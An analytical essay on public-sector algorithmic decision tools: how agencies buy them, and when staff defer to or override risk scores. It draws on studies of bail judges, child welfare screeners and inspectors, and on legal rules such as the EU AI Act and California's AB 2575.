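An employer can explain a system to its staff only if it understands what it has bought. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

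In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, officials score the proposals, and the best bidders demonstrate their systems. The city must then sign a contract before it can use the system. After harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Vendors often refused to answer questions, saying the information was their intellectual property. For example, they declined to break down a system's accuracy by demographic group. When they did provide figures, the cities could not always interpret them. A privacy manager said her department would ask for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but not know what value was good enough. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that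 it would give people wrong information.

Many purchases never went through the formal process. Staff could buy cheap tools on a government payment card, accept free ones, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated. Cities exempt small purchases so they can concentrate on the riskiest ones. This is sensible for office furniture, but the price of software is a poor guide to the harm it can do. For example, one employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

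One city required an AI review before any purchase, and its IT director turned down a product when the vendor said that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented in the sample. They did not interview the frontline staff who use the systems, or the vendors, who may have had good reasons for some refusals. Their findings show what buyers often did not know, but not whether this lack of knowledge changed how staff responded to a system's output.

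*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people at three US agencies: six agency leaders, six people who developed or analysed AI tools, two frontline managers and only two frontline workers. The frontline staff said they had no chance to influence what a model should predict, or whether workers would be free to use their discretion with it. The agencies brought frontline workers in later, to try out an existing tool.

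One worker said colleagues in a pilot ran the tool without really evaluating it. They may have been afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. A manager who received few complaints from such a pilot could easily conclude that staff approved of the tool, and be surprised when they later objected to its outputs.

Frontline workers were worried about who would enter the data, whether different offices would record it consistently, and how much work this would add. Leaders and developers also tended to misread the objections they did hear as ignorance of the technology or fear of losing jobs, and talked about "convincing" the workers. Managers who have already decided that objections come from people who don't understand algorithms may judge later overrides in the same way.

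Two of the three agencies developed AI tools themselves, so an employer can exclude its staff from these decisions even when no vendor is involved. A vendor can add another obstacle. At the agency that bought its tools, a city council member noticed that software for rating road conditions favoured repairs in the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The vendor refused to explain this pattern because the information was proprietary. Tougher contracts might help, but one leader feared that companies would sell to less demanding customers instead.

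### When is adoption evidence of quality?

Most staff never see how a system is bought, and they may reasonably assume that their employer checked it before adopting it. Whether this is a good reason to trust the system depends on how well the employer can tell good tools from bad ones.

Suppose there are 200 tools on the market, and half of them are good. One agency would adopt 80% of the good tools and 40% of the bad ones, which makes 80 good and 40 bad. If a caseworker there knows only that her agency adopted a tool, the chance that it is good is 80 in 120, or 67%. Another agency would adopt 80% of the good tools and 70% of the bad ones. Its staff should put the chance at 80 in 150, or 53%, barely above the 50% for a tool picked at random.

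When half of the candidates are good, and the agency adopts a share *g* of the good tools and a share *b* of the bad ones, the chance that an adopted tool is good is

*g* / (*g* + *b*).

Only the ratio of *g* to *b* matters. An agency that adopted 8% of good tools and 4% of bad ones would reject nearly everything it was offered, but its staff would still have only a 67% chance of working with a good tool. A long and demanding purchasing process therefore gives staff little reason to trust a tool unless it tests the right things. The standard IT reviews that Johnson and colleagues describe covered matters such as security, ease of set-up and compatibility with the city's other software. Thorough reviews of this kind give staff good reason to believe that the software is secure, but little reason to believe that its scores are accurate.

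Other agencies' use of the same system can also be misleading. If three agencies each reviewed a tool independently, as accurately as the first agency in the example, and all adopted it, the chance that it is good would rise to 89%. If only one of them reviewed it and the other two piggybacked on its contract, the chance would stay at 67%.

An employer could give its staff better evidence about a system by telling them what it tested, on whose cases, and what would have made it reject the system. Staff in the city where the IT director turned down a secretive vendor have more reason to trust the tools they do have. But a tool's quality is only a starting point for judging one of its outputs, because a caseworker who visited the family last month may know something that outweighs it.

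### Getting used to a score

*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) examines how a risk score became accepted in a mid-sized English police force that did its own risk modelling. Since 2016, the force has scored all suspects and convicted offenders in its database by multiplying an estimate of how likely each person is to reoffend by a harm score. The harm score adds up fixed values for all the person's offences, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, so three burglaries count for more than a murder. An officer who thinks this is absurd can decide not to pursue a particular burglar, but she can't report his score as an error, because the software calculated it correctly.

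The seven officers and managers Marciniak interviewed in 2018 gave several reasons for accepting the scores. They saw the scores as more objective than officers' snap judgements, could compare them with the underlying case files, and knew that other authorities used similar ones. They understood only in general terms how the force calculated the scores, although the software included an explanation. Like the caseworker who assumes that her agency tested its tool, they relied partly on the judgement of others. This also illustrates how organisations gain legitimacy by adopting what respected organisations already use.

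Once the force had the scores, officers found them hard to ignore. In meetings about how to use their resources, they had to justify their choices with reference to the scores, especially when they disregarded one. A chief inspector feared that after a serious crime someone would point to a high score and ask a question nobody could have asked before the force introduced the scores: "It was there. Why didn't you do it?"

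Even so, the officers often disagreed with the scores. They removed one woman from a priority list after her file showed that she was one of more than 20 people arrested in a murder inquiry and had never been charged. They also pursued low-scoring people whose behaviour worried local residents, and set aside many high-scoring people because there were too few staff to deal with them. The chief inspector was comfortable leaving a high score alone as long as someone had looked at it and made a decision.

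In this force, adoption seems to have made officers feel obliged to consider the scores but not to follow them. The software's design probably made it easier to disagree, since officers could open the case files and find the reason for a high score, which is impossible when a vendor keeps everything secret. But Marciniak interviewed some of the force's keenest and most experienced users, and he had only their accounts of how they made decisions. Junior officers may have found it harder to disregard a score.

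Staff may also change before a tool reaches them. In *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool*, Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi (2024) used interviews and documents to trace how the French public employment service came to accept statistical profiling, which predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment. They attribute this acceptance partly to technical and political changes in the tool, and partly to broader changes in how the service was organised and managed. They consider this gradual process powerful, and perhaps irreversible, because it transforms frontline advisers before the service deploys the tool.

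"Irreversible" is a strong conclusion to draw from the history of one service. But if Delpierre and colleagues are right about the timing, researchers could easily miss the employer's influence. If they compared advisers' decisions in the month before a tool's launch with the month after and found little difference, they might conclude that adoption had no effect, even though managers had spent years getting advisers used to sorting people the way the tool does. The French study covers how the tool became acceptable but not how often advisers later departed from its results, so it can't show whether this happened.

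### AI summaries in asylum cases

Some systems affect a decision without recommending one. The Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers two tools that use GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other answers questions about the department's policy documents on the countries applicants have fled. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that the department fully rolled out the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

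Neither tool recommends whether to grant asylum, so a caseworker has no recommendation to override. But if a summary leaves out the applicant's account of a beating by police, she may refuse the claim without knowing there was anything to disagree about. This is a kind of omission error, and she could avoid it only by going back to the transcript. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to check the tools' output against the original material.

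Alsherif and Deen report that 9% of the summaries in the department's pilot were unusable, and that 23% of caseworkers had some doubts about the tool's output. If the tool still makes mistakes at that rate, a caseworker who compares a random fifth of her summaries with the transcripts would check about two of the nine flawed summaries in every hundred. Checking them all would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. The department may have improved the tool since the pilot, and a fair assessment would also need to compare its mistakes with those caseworkers make when they summarise interviews themselves.

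The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to understand an AI tool's limits and keep meaningful human control over it. In response to a parliamentary question tabled in April 2026, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles. Alsherif and Deen say that its explanation referred to the "project pilots". If the department meant that the pilots began before the Playbook existed, this might excuse how it ran them. It would not explain the two full rollouts, which both came after the Playbook was published.

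*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, raises similar objections. The lawyers found that in significant respects the department either was not following the Playbook or gave serious cause for concern that it was not. Alsherif and Deen summarise the opinion as concluding that the tools are likely unlawful. The opinion is one side's argument, not a court ruling, and Alsherif works for the group that paid for it. The Home Office says it uses the tools to "aid efficiency", which the lawyers accept is a good aim given the backlog of asylum claims.

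The department created a feedback inbox only after it had deployed the policy search tool. A caseworker can use the inbox to report mistakes she has noticed, but she won't notice the most serious ones if she never reads the transcript.

### From the contract to the override

Researchers have observed several steps through which a purchase might affect overrides, but in different places. City employees have described signing contracts for systems they could not inspect. Frontline workers have said they had no say in how much discretion they would have. English police officers have said they feared being blamed for ignoring a score. Nobody has followed a single system from the contract to the overrides, so it is still an inference that staff defer more when their employer buys a system without understanding it.

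The effect might go the other way. Secrecy about Allegheny's tool left many of its staff distrustful, while Tapestry's allocators more readily followed a model they couldn't understand than one they could. Staff who know nothing about how a system works may find its recommendations hard to dispute, or they may see no reason to follow them.

Johnson and colleagues found that some cities require a review before any software purchase, while others leave it to individual departments. If one city of each kind bought the same product, researchers could compare how often staff overrode it and how often those overrides were right. The cities would also differ in other ways, so a better test would be for one city to adopt a tool in all its offices but share the results of its review with only a randomly chosen half of them.

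## Who overrides, and are they right?

An agency that makes it easier to override a system will probably get more overrides, but those overrides may make its decisions worse. If caseworkers are usually wrong when they disagree with a score, managers who press them to follow it are protecting families. To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed the system, which is much harder than counting overrides.

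### Bail judges against an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made such an estimate for 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

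A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks the city should detain fewer people, even if she agrees with it about which defendants are riskier. To separate such differences from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

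Court records don't show this directly, because some of those low-scoring people were in jail and had no chance to miss a court date. But the court assigns judges to shifts almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how the whole low-scoring group would have behaved. The researchers filled the remaining gap by extending the trend across judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see 11% of them commit misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives 13%, the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing exactly that group. The researchers repeated this at different score cutoffs to get a comparison for every judge.

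Misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is rough and the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%.

The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might have worried more about violence than about missed court dates. Even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

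The 90% is the share of judges whose overrides did more harm than good overall, and those judges may still have made many good ones. The judges also had very little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and included no questions for the defendant. A caseworker who visited a family at home five weeks ago knows things about them that aren't in any database. The study is strong evidence against letting people freely override a decent algorithm when they have little extra information, but weaker evidence about the caseworker.

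### Inspectors who kept to their own plans

Most staff have more goals than a bail judge, and an employee who departs from a prediction may be serving a goal that the prediction doesn't cover. In a draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues looked for this among restaurant inspectors in a large US city. In early 2016 the inspectors' department asked them which restaurants they meant to visit next, and mixed their choices with the top-ranked restaurants from two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other used machine learning and added data from Yelp. Each inspector received a single list in random order and was told to work down it. The department said it had used data to pick the extra restaurants but did not mention algorithms, which makes algorithm aversion a less likely reason for skipping them.

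Both algorithms chose better than the inspectors. On a scale that gives more points to more dangerous violations, restaurants that only the inspectors had picked averaged 6.8 points, and the algorithms' picks averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the sophisticated one. Yet the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked.

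When the city asked why, the most common answer was that the list ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that a restaurant the algorithms recommended was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. The inspectors were not noticeably better than the algorithms at reaching overdue restaurants, popular ones or those with the most serious violations. They may have been following rules of thumb, such as a belief that older businesses and seafood restaurants are dirtier, though there is little evidence that they were. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), who published the study under the same title, were slightly gentler, writing that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other goals, but without improving outcomes.

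The inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and the condition of the others is unknown. If inspectors skipped some of the algorithms' picks because they knew the kitchens were clean, their judgement was better than it looks. The researchers found no sign that inspectors favoured the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but an inspector could know that a kitchen was clean whatever its rank.

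The department had chosen this method, presented it as a "new way of doing inspections" and told staff to follow the order, but they largely carried on as before. Evidently, an employer's instruction alone does not make staff defer, at least when they are used to planning their own day.

### A fault in the software

The algorithms that bail judges and inspectors used worked, but in Allegheny County a software fault made it possible to test what staff do when a score is wrong. After the county introduced its child welfare tool in 2016, the database sometimes returned a zero for facts it held, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. The county did not fix this until February 2019. Call screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the correct records themselves.

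De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. One possible reason is that they could also read the family's file. If a family scored 9 instead of 17 because the software had missed two earlier referrals, a screener who looked only at the score would probably dismiss the call, but one who opened the file would see the referrals and might wonder why the score was so low.

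In a later version of the paper with more robust statistics, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases that required a supervisor's approval, but staff still overrode most of the mistaken recommendations. They were particularly good at catching scores that were too low. The slight bias is consistent with the county's approval rule making screeners more deferential. But the rule applied only to the highest scores, so screeners may have been reacting to an alarming score rather than the rule.

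The fault study and the bail study are compatible because they measure different things. In Allegheny, a "wrong" score was one the software had miscalculated, and most of the errors were small. Screeners could notice when a score did not match the file, but this does not show that they could predict outcomes better than the tool when it worked properly. They also had more time and information than the judges. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report, and the screener heard the caller's account, which the software did not use.

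### What child protection workers added to a score

If people can add something to a score, an agency should get better results from staff with a tool than from staff or the tool alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this in a county child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams did not have to consult the score or follow it. They looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

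Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose cases teams could assess with the tool, compared with the other children. In those cases, the teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those who were healthy. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and the teams did not investigate more of the families with high scores.

The score helped even though it did not make workers more likely to act on high scores. Grimon and Mills found an explanation in the teams' written notes. With the tool, workers wrote more about things it did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The score summed up the family's history, which apparently left workers more time to think about the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

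The workers may also have been judging where a visit would do the most good, which is more useful to an agency than the software's prediction of how likely a child was to enter foster care. For example, if a social worker already visits a family with a 15% risk every week, an investigation might add nothing. It might do much more for a family with an 8% risk if the mother's violent former partner has just moved back in.

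The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so the 21% measures the benefit of giving them a score, not the benefit of their overrides. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers could not let the algorithm decide cases alone, so they estimated how it would have done. They also tested whether a rule forcing teams to investigate high-scoring families would have helped. Workers who were free to use their judgement probably did better than they would have under the rule, and better than the algorithm would have done alone. These estimates rest on more assumptions than the trial, but they are the best evidence so far that discretion can improve on a good score.

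Overrides may have done some good in Georgia as well, where parole officers can supervise someone more or less closely than a risk score recommends. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 cases near the cutoffs between supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 1,254 of them and lighter supervision in 941. Assamidanov and Powell estimate that the stricter choices reduced new arrests, while the lighter ones had no significant effect on arrests and saved staff time. However, closer supervision might reduce arrests for almost anyone, in which case the officers would have achieved as much by choosing those 1,254 people at random.

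### Who follows the score?

Experienced staff seem more willing to depart from a score. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared Allegheny screeners hired before the tool arrived with those hired afterwards. The newer screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely. The experienced screeners were far more likely to call for an investigation, even when the score and other case details were the same.

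That difference could arise because senior screeners had done the job for longer or because they had learned to do it without a score, and the data cannot separate the two causes. If learning without a score matters more, an agency will gradually lose its most independent staff as people retire, however long their replacements stay.

Senior screeners were more independent of the tool, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience helped staff compensate for the software fault. Some of the seniors' disagreement with the tool may also have been about how much risk warrants an investigation, if they worried more about missing a child in danger.

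Newcomers do not rely on software in every workplace. In one inspection department that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed, 4 of the 7 inspectors with less than three years' service used the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 12 of the 15 with three to nine years and 5 of the 10 with over 12 years. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to assume that the Allegheny pattern holds everywhere.

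Whether caseworkers disregard a score also depends on how high or low it is. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. This is sensible enough, because a score of 10 out of 20 gives a caseworker little reason to change her mind in either direction.

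When their decision differed from the score, the caseworkers said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors, and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool.

The complaint that the tool relies too much on the past applies to every score it produces, so a caseworker could use it to dismiss any score she didn't like. The complaint that the tool lacks context is more convincing if she can name what is missing, such as the fact that a grandmother moved in last month. These explanations show how caseworkers justified disagreeing with the tool, but not how often they were right.

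### Saving overrides for later

Staff who think they have a limited number of overrides will not use one every time they spot a mistake. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out what a caseworker should do if she can override only so many times in a given period. Let *W*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect from having *k* overrides available for the next *t* cases. If she has *k* left now and *t* cases still to come after this one, she should override only if the benefit *G* is at least

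*W*(*t*, *k*) − *W*(*t*, *k* − 1),

which is what she gives up later by having one fewer.

Suppose a staff member has one override left and one more case to come after this one. In half of all cases the system is right. In a quarter, an override would prevent 4 units of harm, and in the remaining quarter, 16 units. Saving the override for the last case would therefore prevent 5 units on average (a quarter of 4 plus a quarter of 16). If overriding now would prevent only 4, she should let the mistake stand. She complies even though she is certain the system is wrong and nobody would have objected to this override.

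A staff member with a limited number of overrides should save them for the worst mistakes if a few are far worse than the rest, but use them early if all the mistakes are about equally bad, since she then has little to gain by waiting. A case manager at naviHealth with a few spare days to share among 27 patients faced much the same choice.

Pokharel and colleagues assumed this limit in their model and did not observe it. They compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places had just opened up, and most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. That would make sense if they had a limited number of overrides to use. But the researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past decisions, so an "override"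 here is a departure from a rule they reconstructed. They also acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing, so the data don't establish that caseworkers were rationing overrides.

### Telling good overrides from bad ones

In these studies, the people who were better at overriding the system mostly had, and used, relevant information that it lacked. The stronger and weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic facts such as race.

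The weaker judges also responded to facts that the algorithm ignored, but often to facts that did little to predict misconduct. For example, they were less willing than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state. They also overreacted to recent cases. After a hearing for someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

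College advisers seem to have made good use of information their software lacked. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged struggling students and advisers decided how to help. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on things the software could not know. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. The statistical test does not prove that advisers used such information, because advice that helped every student equally could also have passed it, even if advisers had given it at random.

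The Allegheny and bail results together suggest that experience makes people more willing to disagree with a system, but not necessarily better at doing so. Among bail judges, years on the bench did not predict who did well, and former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges.

A lack of feedback may be the reason. Slightly more than half of the judges' overrides were detentions, and a judge can never find out that a detention was unnecessary. When she releases someone and the police arrest him again, another judge usually handles the new case. She could therefore spend 20 years on the bench and learn very little about her overrides.

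Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which defendants they released went on to commit misconduct, so that judges can learn which facts matter. That might help, but a judge who heard about every release that went badly, and never about a needless detention, could easily become harsher without becoming more accurate. The feedback would be fairer if it also showed her how often defendants like those she detained stayed out of trouble when other judges released them.

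### What is lost when all overrides are costly

Making it harder for everyone to override a system discourages people from acting on their weaker doubts. An employer might reasonably do this after seeing the bail results, but it improves decisions only if the doubts people hold most strongly are also the best founded. For example, a judge who distrusts anyone without a telephone may be very sure of herself, while a more careful colleague who has noticed signs of an untreated illness may have only a moderate doubt and follow the system's recommendation.

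Suppose ten judges in a hypothetical court each override an algorithm 20 times. One judge is right 14 times, and the other nine are right eight times each. All of the best judge's overrides rest on relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Only four of each weaker judge's overrides do, and three of those four are right.

| What the court does | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
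| Lets everyone override freely | 86 | 114 | −28 |
| Halves everyone's overrides | 43 | 57 | −14 |
| Stops all overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets only the best judge override | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| Allows overrides based on a relevant fact the algorithm lacks | 41 | 15 | +26 |

Stopping all overrides is better than leaving things as they are, so the objection to overrides is serious. But the court would lose 86 good decisions, and both selective policies do better. The size of the last figure depends entirely on the numbers I assumed for illustration.

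The court could not easily identify its best judges, however. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably. A court could avoid ranking its judges by asking what fact lay behind each override.

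Elections offer some evidence of how general pressure affects overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, though they should have fallen if the overrides the judges gave up had mostly been mistakes. The pressure therefore seems to have removed good and bad overrides alike, although the extra detentions may have been too few to affect the overall rate, and pressure from voters may work differently from pressure from an employer.

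Overrides are also more valuable when the software fails, and an employer cannot predict when that will happen. In Allegheny County, screeners corrected many of the software's mistaken scores case by case for more than two years without knowing that it was faulty. If the county had barred overrides because the tool was usually right, families whose records the software had missed would have gone without a visit.

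## What makes a right to override usable?

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals, police forces and other deployers of high-risk AI systems to give the people who oversee those systems real power over them. Article 14, which covers the system itself, sets out the right to override and requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

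Adam Hart had the training to see the danger to his patient but not the authority to change the order. The Act doesn't apply to a hospital in Nevada, but even a European hospital might satisfy Article 26 without helping a nurse in his position, because the hospital has to give authority to the overseers it appoints but could appoint only doctors. The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no minimum time for checking an output.

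Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review puts AI used in law enforcement, employment and credit assessment in the first group, and medical devices in the second.

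The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. It also softened a duty already in force, so employers who once had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough now have to take measures to support that understanding. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore requires a police force to help its officers learn about a risk score, but not to give them the authority to depart from it.

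### When following a score counts as automation

European data protection law gives employers a reason to care whether their staff really decide. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

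An employer therefore can't show that a person made the decision just by pointing to the formal right to override. The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so its application to an agency that calculates its own scores is less clear. But an agency whose staff changed only 0.58% of results, as Polish job counsellors once did, would have trouble showing that its staff did more than pass the results on. It might be tempted to require a few more overrides, which would raise the figure without making anyone check more carefully.

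The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how much the decision relies on profiling. The person affected can then contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. However, the Act also allows more decisions to be fully automated than before, so a British employer faces less legal risk if its human review is only a formality.

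American rules on health insurers focus on who may refuse care and on what evidence. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal agency that runs Medicare says a plan may use software to predict how long someone will need care, but may not end the care because of that prediction alone. A 2024 California law requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, according to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024). The American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* reports that Maryland requires insurers to disclose quarterly whether they used AI or other software in decisions against patients.

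These rules protect patients from a refusal that no clinician has considered. They do much less for naviHealth's case managers, whose length-of-stay target discouraged them from asking for more days. A plan could have a doctor sign every refusal and still set such a target.

### Can people do the oversight that the law expects?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggested that people cannot do this reliably, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He concluded that the policies give false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the human who checks it, and blame that human when the system fails.

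Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The findings on bail judges support him, but Allegheny's call screeners corrected many faulty scores, and child protection teams in a randomised trial made better decisions with a score than without one. Those workers had more time and information than the judges.

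This suggests that people's ability to oversee a system depends on their working conditions. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and the right intentions. Spatola (2026) adds in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that these conditions can weaken. He reports that people who got used to direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time and became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

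Green could answer that employers often buy these systems to save the time that oversight requires. If a law promises oversight but employers don't provide the conditions for it, his criticism of the law is right even if people could oversee the systems under better conditions. His demand for evidence is also compatible with the replies, because an agency could test before launch whether its own staff catch errors.

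Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after they have used a system for a while. An agency could do this by planting mistakes, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether security staff notice them. A welfare agency could add invented families with wrong scores to its caseworkers' queues. It would know which scores were wrong, so it could count how many of them staff corrected, which an ordinary override rate can't show. If it also asked caseworkers privately what they had thought of each score, it could separate the errors they missed from the errors they noticed but didn't correct.

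### Protecting staff who override

In 2026 California nearly passed *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (California Legislature, 2026). The June version would have barred employers from retaliating against a health worker "based solely on" her override of a system's output or her reliance on it. Protecting both choices matters because an employee compares what could happen to her if she overrides with what could happen if she doesn't. If her employer can't punish her for either, she can decide on the merits.

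The word "solely" would have weakened the protection, because an employer that disliked a nurse's overrides could usually find another complaint against her. A former naviHealth therapist, for example, said that the company dismissed her for missing her targets and for late paperwork. The June text also required a worker to meet the accepted standard of care. That requirement seems right, but it would have left a nurse unprotected if an override went badly and her employer later decided that it had been careless.

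The bill would also have barred anyone who had "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a system from arguing in court that a worker's failure to override it relieved them of liability. A hospital could still have argued that a nurse shared the fault, but not that her failure to override the system cleared the hospital entirely. The bill is one of the few proposals that treat an institution as responsible for its choice of system.

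The June text would also have let staff ask for a list of the systems their hospital used, with a summary of each one's limits and how it had been validated. The final bill's title, as recorded in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, mentions only the sections on retaliation and liability, so legislators had apparently dropped this provision by the time the bill reached the governor.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards, in which the office has no expertise. He had a point, since it is hard to tell whether a hospital punished a nurse for overriding or for poor care without knowing what good care would have been. But his objection is to who would enforce the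 protection, and the legislature could give that job to a body with clinical knowledge. Bihorac notes that the veto message did not discuss the part of the bill about liability.

Hospitals, doctors and insurers had opposed the bill together, warning in the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 Senate Floor Coalition Oppose Letter* that it would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override an output without review or supervision, and that patients could come to harm. Overrides can do harm, as the bail study found. But the June text restricted what an employer could do to a worker after an override. It would not have prevented a hospital from reviewing the override or asking a doctor to step in.

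Newsom did sign another bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when they use decision support. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists this among the protections that empower doctors "to make the final call". *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that the two they lost were both meant to protect health workers. California has therefore adopted a general duty to preserve clinicians' judgement, but not the other bill's specific protection for a nurse who uses hers to reject an output.

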